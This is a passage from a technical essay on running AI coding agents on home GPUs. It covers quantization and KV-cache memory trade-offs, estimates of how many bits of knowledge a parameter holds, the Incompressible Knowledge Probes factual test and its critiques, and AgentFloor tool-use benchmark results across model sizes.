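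Most models did not have this problem. Error rates rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and domain. Qwen-3.6-27B called missing tools in 0.38% of its calls at 16 bits and 0.47% at 4 bits, and it scored slightly higher at 4 bits. If a model rarely makes a given mistake at 16 bits, a home user therefore risks little by running it at 4 bits, at least on tasks of this length.

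A 4-bit version of GLM-5.2, which a third party had quantized after training, scored within about a point of the 8-bit version on five short benchmarks. Umans suspected that the 4-bit version would do worse on longer tasks and let volunteers use it for four days. Volunteers praised its speed at first, but some went back to the 8-bit version after a few hours because the 4-bit version made too many mistakes. This is weak evidence, since the volunteers knew which version they were using and Umans had told them in advance that it doubted the 4-bit version's quality.

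Umans concludes that post-training quantization is the problem and that quantization-aware training solves it. Its main evidence is that Kimi-K2.7-Code scored 74.1% on SWE-bench Verified in its original 4-bit form and 74.3% after conversion to NVFP4. Both are 4-bit formats, so the comparison can't show how much performance is lost in going from 16 bits to 4. NVIDIA's NVFP4 version of Qwen3.8-27B is also a counterexample. In tests cited by Kim (2026) in *NariQ*, it stayed within 1.6 points of the 16-bit original on Terminal-Bench and solved at least as many tasks on DeepSWE.

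The measurements are noisy enough to reverse some comparisons. In *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3* (edmcman, 2026), quantized versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did better than the 16-bit version, perhaps because they ran into fewer time limits. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) shows that the choice of tasks and the rules for reading a model's tool calls can each change which precision performs best. *QuantClaw* (2026), which covers 104 agent tasks and six models from 9B to 744B, finds that the effect of precision depends strongly on the type of task. A well-quantized 4-bit model seems to lose little on average, but some combinations of model and task lose much more.

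### Below 4 bits

Short tests understate how much a model loses at 3 bits. Kim describes a 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, made with a method called GSQ-RCO, that scored 96.9% on the AIME mathematics competition, against 97.7% for the original. In Unsloth's tests on DeepSWE, the same version solved 63% as many tasks as the original. A DeepSWE task takes an agent about 150 tool calls on average, so small errors have many chances to affect the result.

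Kim, who works at the small company Nari Labs, developed a method aimed at this problem. Many methods adjust the rounding on short pieces of web text. Kim used recorded agent sessions and counted only errors on tokens that the model had written itself, leaving out the long tool outputs it had merely read. The method also gives more bits to the parts of the model where rounding does the most harm. These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B:

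| Bits per weight | File size | DeepSWE tasks solved (of 113) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.6 GB | 44 | 62.6 | 97.7 |
| 3.0 | 10.1 GB | 47 | 63.8 | 98.3 |
| 2.5 | 8.4 GB | 46 | 60.2 | 96.5 |
| 2.0 | 6.8 GB | 33 | 52.4 | 86.0 |

The 16-bit file also contains parts for images and for faster generation that the smaller files leave out.

The model looks as good as the original at 2.5 bits but is clearly worse at 2.0. At 2.5 bits it scored 2.4 points lower than the original on Terminal-Bench (standard error 3.2) and 1.5 points higher on DeepSWE's partial-credit score (standard error 3.6), so a true loss of five points on both would still be compatible with the data. The result covers only one model and comes from the company that publishes the files.

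Other evidence suggests a higher limit. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models on tool use in Polish and advises against running them below 3 bits for agentic work. Two of the models have only 7B and 11B parameters, and smaller models seem to tolerate rounding less well. Unsloth warns against using its own 1-bit versions of Qwen3.8-27B as agents because they loop or fail to call tools, although they still answer short factual questions.

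Better rounding can't lower the limit much further. Kim notes that at 2 bits, the best codes are already within about 10% of the theoretical minimum error for normally distributed weights (0.069 against 0.063). Removing a bit quadruples this minimum, so closing the remaining gap would save only about 0.07 bits per weight. Further progress has to come from putting the errors where they do less harm, as Kim does, or from training models at low precision, though Kumar and colleagues suspect that training below 4 bits isn't worthwhile.

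Large mixture-of-experts models are the best evidence that fitting larger models into the same memory can still bring gains. On Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, Unsloth measured 71.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 at full precision, 69.7% at 4 bits, 68.4% at 3 bits, 65.8% at 2 bits and 55.7% at 1 bit. Unsloth also reports that a 1-bit version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores 54.0% on DeepSWE. That model has 125B parameters, 6B of them active, plus another 51B in lookup tables, according to Vultr, a cloud company. In Unsloth's tests, the 27B model solved about 40% of the tasks at 16 bits, so the larger model did better even at 1 bit.

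Unsloth's "1-bit" file for the 27B model takes 6.2 GB, which is actually about 1.8 bits per parameter. At that average, the 125B parameters of Flash-Next would take 29 GB. They would just fit on an RTX 5090, with the lookup tables in ordinary memory and very little room for context. Going from 4 bits to 1.8 gives 1.15 doublings in the number of parameters that fit in the same memory, and there can't be many more such steps.

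### Shrinking the KV cache

The size of the KV cache depends on how many attention heads store keys and values, and in how many layers. An attention head is a part of a layer that looks up information in earlier text. In the original transformer design, every head stores its own keys and values. According to Qwen, Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers and 24 attention heads of 256 numbers each. If all 64 layers used the original design at 16 bits, each token would take 2 × 64 × 24 × 256 × 2 bytes, or 1.5 MiB. A context of 131,072 tokens would need 192 GiB, more than three times the size of the 16-bit model.

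Three changes bring this down to something a home card can hold:

| Design | Per token | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every head stores its own keys and values | 1,536 KiB | 192 GiB |
| Grouped-query attention, 4 key-value heads | 256 KiB | 32 GiB |
| Ordinary attention in only 16 of 64 layers | 64 KiB | 8 GiB |
| The same with an 8-bit cache | 32 KiB | 4 GiB |

In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. In Qwen3.8-27B, six heads share each set, which makes the cache six times smaller. The other 48 layers use linear attention, which replaces the growing list of keys and values with a fixed-size table that the model updates at every token. In this model, the tables together take about 75 MB at 16 bits. They can't keep every detail of a long text, which is a reason to use ordinary attention in some layers.

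Latent attention instead stores one compressed list of numbers per token and layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 use it, according to the Hugging Face article *Qwen3.5*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a further reduction, to about 2% of the cache that a common grouped-query design would need for a million tokens. For a 64-layer model with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers, that would mean roughly 5 GB instead of 262 GB.

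Combining a smaller cache with lower-precision weights matters most for cheaper cards. DeepSWE tasks have a median context of 92,000 tokens, for which Qwen3.8-27B needs 5.6 GiB of cache at 16 bits or 2.8 GiB at 8 bits. On a 16 GB card with 2 GiB of overhead, Kim's 3-bit file leaves room for about 57,000 tokens with a 16-bit cache and 115,000 with an 8-bit one. But Kim has not yet tested a quantized cache, and Jang and colleagues kept theirs at 16 bits, so it isn't clear that agents would do as well with both the weights and the cache quantized.

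Shrinking the cache further would bring only a modest gain on an RTX 5090. An 8 GiB cache and 2 GiB of overhead leave about 20 GiB for weights. Removing the cache completely would raise that to 28 GiB, or half a doubling.

### Keeping experts in system memory

Offloading slows a mixture-of-experts model much less than a dense one, because each token needs only a few of the experts. The graphics card can hold the attention layers, the cache and other parts that every token uses, while most of the experts stay in system memory. The computer's main processor runs the chosen experts and sends back only their results, so the weights do not have to move. The time per token is roughly

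GB read on the card ÷ card bandwidth + GB read in system memory ÷ system bandwidth

A common desktop with two channels of DDR5-5600 memory has about 90 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Suppose an RTX 5090 holds 25 GB of weights and the active weights are spread evenly between the card and system memory.

| Model at 4 bits | Weights | Held in system memory | Read there per token | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
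| 70B dense | 38 GB | 13 GB | 13 GB | 6 tokens/s |
| 125B, 6B active | 68 GB | 43 GB | 2 GB | 43 tokens/s |

An agent that writes 20,000 tokens would need at least 52 minutes with the dense model and eight minutes with the larger sparse one. Placing the parts that every token uses on the GPU first would make the sparse model even faster.

Users report speeds in this range. Hacker News commenter genpfault ran Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80B model with 3B active parameters, on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XTX. The model needs about 46 GB at 4 bits, more than the card's 24 GB, but still produced about 39 tokens per second. Another commenter, in the discussion *Unsloth Dynamic 2.0 GGUFs*, reported 63 tokens per second for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on a 16 GB RTX 5080 with a 200,000-token context. Each figure is a single report from an uncontrolled setup, and neither includes the time to read a long prompt.

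Reading is harder to speed up than writing, because each token is routed to its own experts and a long prompt uses nearly all of them. If the card does the reading, all 43 GB must be transferred to it for every batch of tokens. That takes two-thirds of a second at about 64 GB/s, the theoretical limit of the connection to an RTX 5090. For 92,000 tokens in batches of 512, the transfers alone would take about two minutes. Larger batches reduce this time, and an agent that keeps its cache has to read only the new text at each step.

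Dense models need to fit entirely in GPU memory, but this matters much less for sparse models. A sparse model like Flash-Next can run usefully on a computer with one consumer GPU and enough system memory, so "fits on one GPU" is a poor criterion for it. At 4 bits, it would need about 70 GB of system memory, including the lookup tables, and that memory has also become more expensive in the 2026 shortage.

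The common rule of thumb for comparing sparse and dense models also seems to underestimate Flash-Next. The geometric mean of its 125B total and 6B active parameters is about 27B, so the rule predicts that it will perform like Qwen3.8-27B. Yet even its 1-bit version beat the 27B model by about 14 points on DeepSWE. Differences in training or the lookup tables could explain part of the gap, but home users who rule out every model larger than their card's memory may be missing more capable ones.

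### Which gains can be repeated

At T = 3.5, the lag formula turns these savings into months:

| Change | Doublings | Months of lag removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 4 bits | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 4 to 2.5 bits | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 2.5 to 1.8 bits | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| No KV cache instead of 8 GiB | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 125B sparse model instead of 40B dense | up to 1.6 | up to 5.8 |

These are upper limits, because they assume that saving memory doesn't reduce quality. Home users already have the seven months in the first row, since Epoch AI's ceiling of 40B for a 32 GB card assumes about 4 bits per weight. The step to 2.5 bits looks achievable if others confirm Kim's results. Below that, a dense 27B model loses capability quickly, and even a perfect method would soon have no bits left to remove. Frontier companies can also use lower precision to serve larger models, which would offset some or all of the reduction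 in the lag.

Offloading can keep helping as system memory grows and developers make models sparser, although system bandwidth limits how many active parameters a home computer can use. Training is the only source of improvement here with no obvious limit nearby. In Qwen's own tests, Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.2% on DeepSWE, up from 13.3% for Qwen3.6-27B, which has the same number of parameters and was released about four months earlier.

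## Theory and tests of how much knowledge a parameter can hold

A model's weights hold a limited amount of information, so a task that requires enough stored information has a minimum model size. This minimum is easiest to calculate for facts. A model can work out 17 × 24 from a general method, but it has to store the fact that the USTC Hackergame, a Chinese hacking contest, began in 2014, because it can't derive the year.

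### How many bits fit in a parameter

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a founding year could be any of about 500 years, storing it takes log₂(500), or about 9 bits. A complete fact takes more, because the model also has to connect the year to the right name. If a task requires F facts of b bits each, and one parameter holds c bits, the smallest model that can know them all has

N = F × b ÷ c

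parameters. Ten billion facts of 50 bits each would require 250B parameters at c = 2, far too many for a consumer GPU.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured c with artificial data. They trained models on facts written as triples, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), and controlled the datasets so that they knew how many bits of knowledge each contained. They conclude that language models can store up to 2 bits of knowledge per parameter.

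*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random data instead. Random data has no pattern, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. The amount memorised is how many fewer bits it takes to write the data down with the model's help than without it. The researchers trained hundreds of models of 500,000 to 1.5B parameters on larger and larger datasets until this amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

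*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same procedure and got only 0.78 bits. Its smallest model had roughly 5,000 parameters, judging by its fitted line, and it describes its figures as amounts the models achieved, not upper limits. It is therefore weak evidence about a 27B model, but it does show that c is not a constant of nature. For a 27B model, the estimates give:

| Basis | Bits per parameter | Total for 27B |
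|---|---|---|
| Random data, very small models | 0.78 | 21 billion bits (2.6 GB) |
| Artificial facts | 2 | 54 billion bits (6.8 GB) |
| Random data, models up to 1.5B | 3.6 | 97 billion bits (12.2 GB) |
| The whole 4-bit file | 4.3 | 117 billion bits (14.6 GB) |

At 50 bits per fact, 54 billion bits is about 1.1 billion facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that models still hold 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after quantization to 8 bits, so by their estimate three quarters of the bits in an 8-bit file store no facts. Files at 4 bits, the usual precision on home cards, have less spare capacity. A file can't contain more information than its size, so a 27B model that had memorised 3.6 bits per parameter would need over 80% of its 4-bit file to store that information, and rounding the weights would probably destroy some of it. At 2 bits per weight, where Kim's version of Qwen3.8-27B became clearly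 worse, a model with 2 bits of knowledge per parameter would have no room for anything else.

Real models seem to store much less knowledge than these limits allow. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7B model could store more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined, but no 7B model comes close to that. The limits assume ideal training, which repeats each fact often enough for the model to learn it. Measuring what developers achieve in practice requires testing their models.

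### A test with 1,400 questions

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, is such a test. Li put 1,400 factual questions to 201 models that had no access to search. He took 557 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 from records of computer science researchers. GPT-5 wrote another 401, which were mostly easy because it could not write questions beyond its own knowledge.

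Li used six "landmark" models to sort the questions into seven tiers of 200. A question belongs to a landmark's tier if that landmark answers it correctly and the next smaller one does not.

| Tier | Landmark | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen2.5 7B | Composer of the Enigma Variations |
| 3 | Qwen3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen3 235B | Research field of Peter Druschel |
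| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1,000B) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
| 7 | None | Country of the mountain Tadekho Hill |

On questions about researchers, a model must also name a paper, system, institution or co-author to earn full marks, since it could otherwise guess a popular field. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores, and wrong answers carry no penalty. The published results exclude 89 questions that an automated check flagged, mostly because several people or places shared a name.

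Across 93 open-weight models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of size:

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(size in billions)

The line explains 91% of the variation in scores. It predicts a score of 47% for a 27B model and 72% for a 1,000B model, a gain of about 4.8 points per doubling of size.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models allow a cleaner comparison, because one developer released them in the same generation:

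| Model | Active parameters | Overall | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 9B | 44.1 | 68 | 28 | 8 |
| 27B | 27B | 51.8 | 84 | 49 | 17 |
| 35B-A3B | 3B | 54.8 | 90 | 55 | 21 |
| 122B-A10B | 10B | 61.3 | 95 | 80 | 39 |
| 397B-A17B | 17B | 64.7 | 92 | 82 | 49 |

The scores follow the total number of parameters. The 35B model uses a ninth as many parameters per token as the dense 27B model, yet it scores slightly higher. Li finds the same pattern across 41 mixture-of-experts models, where total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters explain 41%. This makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts.

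Home users can therefore get more factual knowledge from a sparse model with its experts in system memory. The floor for facts applies to all the memory that holds the model, including the part outside the graphics card. By the estimate of 2 bits per parameter, the 125B parameters of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next have room for 250 billion bits, over four times as much as a 27B model. (Sparse models may hold somewhat less per parameter, since Allen-Zhu and Li reportedly found about 1.4 bits for them.)

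### Factual recall over time

If the densing law applied to facts, a new model would know as much as an older one of twice its size after 3.5 months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, by fitting

score = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(size) + β₂ × months

with the score as a fraction between 0 and 1. The coefficient β₂ is the monthly gain for models of equal size. With size alone in the equation, β₁ is 0.149, so the densing law predicts a β₂ of 0.149 × log₁₀(2) ÷ 3.5, or 0.0129. That would be 1.3 points a month and about 42 points over the whole period. The fitted value is 0.0013, or about 4 points over the whole period. Its 95% interval runs from −0.0004 to 0.0033, which includes zero and excludes the prediction by a wide margin.

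The result rules out progress at the densing law's rate, but not slow progress. At a gain of 0.0013 a month, factual density doubles about every 33 months, or about every 13 months at the top of the interval. Without the six models below 1B parameters, the gain rises to 0.0020 a month and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.06). Part of the gain may come from newer models reasoning before they answer. Controlling for that and for mixture-of-experts designs reduces the gain to 0.0007 a month.

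In the earlier example of a 1,024B frontier model and a 32B home model, the gap is five doublings. A home model would match the frontier model's factual recall after nearly 14 years if each doubling takes 33 months, after about five and a half years if each takes 13 months, and never if there is no trend.

Individual models vary a lot around this average. Qwen3.5-27B, released in February 2026, scores 51.8%. That is higher than Qwen2.5-72B, released 17 months earlier (49.7%), but lower than Llama-3-70B, released in April 2024 (57.0%). A developer's choice of training data can evidently matter as much as two years of general progress.

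Li also compares the trend with that of common benchmarks, using scores that developers published:

| Test | Models | Gain per month at equal size |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 points |
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | 93 | 0.09 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 points |

Scores on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, hardly change over time. Scores rise fastest on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning. This agrees with the Qwen3.6 results, where agentic scores jumped in two months and knowledge scores stayed flat. However, ten models are too few to measure a trend precisely, and contamination or tuning could explain part of the rise on the popular benchmarks.

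### Problems with the test

The work is a single-author preprint, and its history is a reason for caution. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, re-ran the first edition and found that its code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the text. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the questions about researchers. Li replied that he and his coding agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that he had released the work knowing it was premature.

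These errors affected the size estimates for closed models most. The estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion after Sturb and LawrenceC corrected both problems. Li's revised edition, which drops the penalty for wrong answers, gives 4.7 trillion. Replacing 9.7 trillion with 1.5 trillion in the lag formula shortens the lag by more than nine months at T = 3.5.

The flat trend over time was much more robust. Sturb and LawrenceC refitted it with adjustments for developer and model family, without reasoning variants, without the open-weight landmark models, and with both ways of treating negative scores. The monthly change stayed within 0.004 of zero every time. They agree that factual recall at a given size has not improved, but say this does not refute the densing law in general, because Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover factual recall.

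They gave less weight to the gap between the correlations for total and active parameters, because most of the mixture-of-experts models have 10B to 40B active parameters, and such a narrow range makes any correlation look weak. When they estimated each count from a model's score, the typical error was a factor of 1.69 for active parameters and 1.49 for total parameters. The Qwen3.5 comparison is therefore better evidence than the correlations.

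One of Li's filters also makes knowledge look more closely tied to model size than it is. He dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller landmark model had answered correctly and a larger one had not. Li treats this pattern as a sign that the question is ambiguous, and often it will be, but sometimes the smaller model has stored a fact that the larger one has not. The filter removes those cases too.

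If the filter also hides a trend over time, it is more likely to hide a decline in what models know than a gain. To hide a gain, it would have to remove questions that newer small models answer and older large ones miss. It cannot do so directly, because the landmark models get newer as they get larger. The two smallest date from 2024, the next two from 2025 and the largest two from early 2026. The filter removes questions that an older, smaller model answered and a newer, larger one missed, and those would, if anything, suggest that models have lost facts over time.

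The filter may still exaggerate the contrast with the densing law, because the predicted gain depends on β₁, the effect of size. Even if the filter inflated that effect by half, the prediction would only fall from 0.0129 to 0.0086, still far above the interval. SimpleQA has no such filter and shows no trend either. The checks by Sturb and LawrenceC can't show whether the filter exaggerated the contrast, since they reused the questions that survived it. Restoring the dropped questions and refitting the trend would be a simple test.

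The tiers are noisy because Li asked each model each question only once, so a single slip can move a question to a harder tier. For example, the date of the Battle of Hastings is in tier 3, which implies that Qwen2.5 7B got it wrong, but a 7B model can very likely recall that date.

A model can also hold a fact that doesn't appear in its answers. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, against 72.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mainly because it declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 60.1% to 77.3% when it reasoned first, with the same weights. The formula would estimate 181B parameters from DeepSeek's lower score and 2,200B from its higher one. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, proposes looking for such hidden knowledge by checking how often a model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, instead of asking it to produce an answer.

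If newer open models declined to answer more often than older ones, the test would miss some of their knowledge and understate progress. The first edition provides a rough check because it subtracted points for wrong answers, so a refusal scored higher than a wrong answer. Its trend was no better, at −0.0010 a month, so refusals are unlikely to hide a large gain.

The most important objection is that the theoretical limit may not cause the flat trend. A 7B model could in theory hold all of Wikipedia, yet Qwen3 235B, with more than 30 times as many parameters, could not give the founding year of Eliot, Maine, the kind of fact found in an encyclopedia. The theoretical limit can't explain that failure. The year more likely appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to learn it.

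Li's analysis supports this explanation. In his data, models recognise researchers with a very popular software tool or a Wikipedia page at least 86% of the time, however few citations those researchers have. He concludes that a model learns a fact if enough documents state it. A developer could therefore teach a small model selected facts by repeating them in training. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that adding the name of the source website to each training text greatly increases how much knowledge a model stores, because the model learns to prioritise sources rich in facts.

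The flat trend therefore reflects what developers have done so far. They had little reason to teach small models obscure facts, such as the founding years of towns, and much more reason to train them on mathematics and code. If developers start to care about obscure facts, 27B models could recall considerably more of them before reaching the limit of 2 bits per parameter.

### Facts and skills

Li divides a model's parameters into three parts:

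N = N_fact + N_proc + N_ling

The first term covers stored facts, N_proc covers procedural skills such as reasoning and tool use, and N_ling covers command of language. He argues that better training shrinks N_proc and N_ling, but that information theory sets a lower limit on the first term.

This division is an assumption, because Li did not measure how many parameters each part takes, and the same parameters may serve several purposes. Morris and colleagues observed that models memorise until their capacity is full, then begin to generalise and memorise less of the particular data. Facts and skills would then compete for the same capacity, so training a small model harder on skills may push out some of its facts.

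The equation also implies that a model has more room for facts if its skills take up fewer parameters. Suppose that in 2023 facts took up half of a model's parameters and skills the other half, and that newer methods can fit the same skills into a tenth of that space. Facts could then take up 95% of the model, which is 0.9 doublings more and would add about 4 points to its score. Li's fit gives about the same gain for the whole period, but its interval is too wide to show whether this happened.

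Any skill can only be compressed to some minimum size, just as a program that sorts a list can't be shorter than a certain length. No general method can find the shortest possible program, so theory can't give the size of the smallest model that can debug a repository. Rising benchmark scores show that developers had not reached that size by 2026, but they don't show how far away it was.

Practical skills also contain many facts. A model that repairs software has to store the names of commands, the order of a function's arguments and the usual causes of an error message. These facts can't be compressed any further than other facts can.

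### Looking facts up

An agent doesn't have to remember everything, because it can search the web, read documentation or open a library's source code. Small models with search have beaten much larger models without it. In 2022, Izacard and colleagues at Meta built Atlas, an 11B model that reads passages from a text collection before it answers. With only 64 training examples, it scored over 42% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, about 3 points better than a 540B model without search. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports that Mallen and colleagues (2023) found search helps most with less popular facts, where a model's own memory fails.

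These tests favour search because each question names the thing to look up and a single passage usually contains the answer. An agent that repairs software has to decide what to search for, and often whether to search at all.

Search also uses memory for context in place of memory for weights. At 2 bits per parameter, a 50-bit fact takes 25 parameters, or about 14 bytes with 4-bit weights. A 20-token sentence stating the same fact takes 1.25 MiB in the KV cache of Qwen3.6-27B, roughly 100,000 times as much. The agent needs that space only while it works on the task, so looking up a few facts takes almost none of the available memory. But 20 documentation pages of 5,000 tokens each would nearly fill the context that fits on a 24 GB card. If the weights already store the information about a library, the agent can use that space for the code it has to repair.

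Some knowledge is hard to look up because nothing prompts the agent to search for it. If an agent can't recall that a library function exists, it will write its own version. If it can recall the function's name, it can look up the arguments. Names are also easier to recall than details. For well-known places and institutions, the models in Li's test gave the right name 73% of the time and the right founding year only 47% of the time. For obscure entities, they gave the right name only 30% of the time, so an agent would often have nothing to search for. Small models should therefore do relatively well with popular libraries and badly with rare ones.

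An agent also has to detect when it is unsure. On the hard questions in tier 5, Qwen3.5-27B scored 17% and answered 79% of them wrong, so it almost never said that it didn't know. An agent that does this will call a function that doesn't exist instead of checking the documentation. It may also miss an error in a page it has found, since it has nothing to compare the page with.

Whether a model declines questions it can't answer depends more on training than on size. In Li's results, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51% in tier 3 and answered only 12% of the questions wrongly, and in tier 5 it declined almost everything. Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly the same size, answered 61% of the tier 3 questions wrongly. A home model could therefore be trained to search when it needs to, without more parameters. Spotting a plausible mistake in a source is harder because it also takes knowledge of the subject.

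Coding benchmarks show little sign so far that a lack of facts holds back home models. Qwen3.5-27B trails the 397B model by 13 points on Li's test but by only 1.2 points on SWE-benchVerified. However, the SWE-bench tasks come from well-known Python projects, which even small models have seen many times in training. The gap could be much wider on rare programming languages, old hardware or specialised scientific software. It might be narrower again on a company's private code, which neither model has memorised and both have to read.

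The capacity limit therefore implies a minimum model size only for agentic tasks that require more facts than a small model can store, and only if the agent can't look up the missing ones in time. Researchers could look for such tasks by giving small and large models the same bugs to fix in popular and obscure libraries, with and without documentation. If the small models fell behind only on the obscure libraries, and caught up once they could read the documentation, home users would need better search tools more than larger models.

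## Tests of agents across model sizes

A model could be too small to work as an agent because it lacks facts or because it lacks skills, such as choosing the right tool, filling in its arguments and deciding what to do with the result. Researchers can look for a minimum size by giving the same tasks to models of many sizes and seeing which ones fail.

### A ladder of tool-use tasks

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *AgentFloor*, built 30 small tasks for this purpose. They sorted the tasks into six tiers of five, and each tier adds one new demand:

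| Tier | What the model has to do | Steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Follow instructions without tools | 1 |
| A | Call one tool | 2 |
| B | Call two tools, using the first result in the second call | 4 |
| C | Choose the next action depending on a result | 6 |
| D | Combine several sources and recover when they conflict | 8 |
| E | Plan a long task and respect constraints throughout | 10 |

The models get eight simple tools, such as searching records or checking a constraint, and a small made-up database. To pass, a model has to reach the right answer through the required tool calls without errors such as inventing a tool. Karmakar and Chatterjee ran 16 open-weight models through Ollama, a program for running models at home, and compared them with GPT-5. Each open model attempted each task 25 times, with several wordings of the prompt. These are the percentages of runs that passed:

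| Model | Size | A0 | A | B | C | D | E | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunctionGemma | 0.27B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 80 | 44 | 39 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 29 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 76 | 69 | 40 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2B | 44 | 68 | 80 | 40 | 32 | 0 | 44 |
| Granite 4 | 3B | 84 | 80 | 56 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Ministral 3 | 3B | 72 | 88 | 56 | 16 | 20 | 4 | 43 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4B | 68 | 96 | 76 | 32 | 4 | 0 | 46 |
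| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4B | 92 | 76 | 72 | 20 | 36 | 0 | 49 |
| Ministral 3 | 8B | 75 | 84 | 84 | 56 | 16 | 16 | 55 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 80 | 76 | 64 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Ministral 3 | 14B | 49 | 24 | 28 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 19 |
| Qwen3 | 14B | 88 | 92 | 84 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| gpt-oss | 20B | 72 | 76 | 68 | 22 | 18 | 1 | 43 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24B | 96 | 93 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 | 26B | 100 | 96 | 72 | 59 | 32 | 0 | 60 |
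| Qwen3 | 32B | 76 | 96 | 72 | 36 | 9 | 0 | 48 |
| Average of the 16 | | 72 | 72 | 57 | 23 | 13 | 2 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | not published | 80 | 98 | 82 | 51 | 42 | 10 | 60 |

The open models' average falls most steeply between tiers B and C, and GPT-5's score also drops by 31 points there. Tier C is the first that requires the model to make a decision based on a result. Neither GPT-5 nor any of the open models reliably passes 60% of runs on tier C, D or E. The open models' average is 25 to 29 points below GPT-5's score on every tier from A to D, but the ratio of GPT-5's score to that average grows from 1.4 on tier A to over 3 on tier D.

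The best open model, Gemma 4 26B, ties with GPT-5 overall and clearly trails it only on tier E, where Gemma passed no runs and GPT-5 passed 10%. The smaller Ministral 3 8B scored 16% on that tier, so model size does not clearly explain the gap.

Above 2B, larger models do only slightly better. The five models from 2B to 4B average 44% overall, the four from 8B to 14B average 41%, and the four from 20B to 32B average 47%. Two models with odd results lower the averages of the larger groups. Ministral 3 14B does worse than the 8B version on every tier, and Mistral Small drops from 93% with one tool to 16% with two. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect that a mismatch in the format of its tool calls causes the drop. Without these two models, the averages are 44%, 48% and 50%, so the largest models score six points higher than models roughly an eighth of their size.

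With only five tasks per tier, a different set could change the scores a lot. The published confidence intervals account for different wordings and repeated runs but not for the choice of tasks. The grading is also doubtful in at least one case. All of GPT-5's failures on tier A0 come from a single task, where it used technical terms that the keyword check didn't recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee blame GPT-5, since smaller models pass the task, but the check seems at least partly at fault.

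A tie with GPT-5 on these tasks is also weak evidence of how a model would do on harder work. Gemma 4 26B appears to be the same model as Gemma4-26B-A4B, which did far worse than Qwen3.6-27B in Alibaba's SWE-bench Verified tests. The harness may explain part of that gap, but AgentFloor evidently measures whether a model can use tools, which is only part of repairing software.

### Prompts and harnesses

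If the models failed because of the way the researchers ran them, a different prompt or harness might help. Karmakar and Chatterjee tried four changes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell the model that it must submit its answer with a tool | Ministral 3 8B went from 0 to 5 passes out of 5 on one tier E task; four other models stayed at 0 |
| Allow twice as many steps | GPT-5 went from 1 to 4 passes out of 9 on the same task and gained almost nothing elsewhere |
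| Turn off reasoning in Qwen3 | On tier B, the 32B model gained 12 points, the 8B model lost 9 and the 14B model lost 12 |
| Make the model plan first, then act, then submit | All four models got worse, by 5 to 33 points |

Ministral 3 8B had been solving its task correctly but writing the answer as ordinary text, and a reminder was enough to fix this. The same model's performance fell the most when it was told to plan first, because it followed the instruction not to call tools yet, wrote a plan, and stopped.

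No single change helped every model, because the models fail in different ways. On tier E, GPT-5 gave up early in 39% of runs and planned without acting in another 24%. Gemma 4 26B ran out of steps in 41% of runs and called tools that don't exist in 36%. Some of these failures may come from the step limit, since tier E tasks need 8 to 12 tool calls and models get 10 steps. Karmakar and Chatterjee expect that Gemma would use extra steps only to call more nonexistent tools, but they did not test this.

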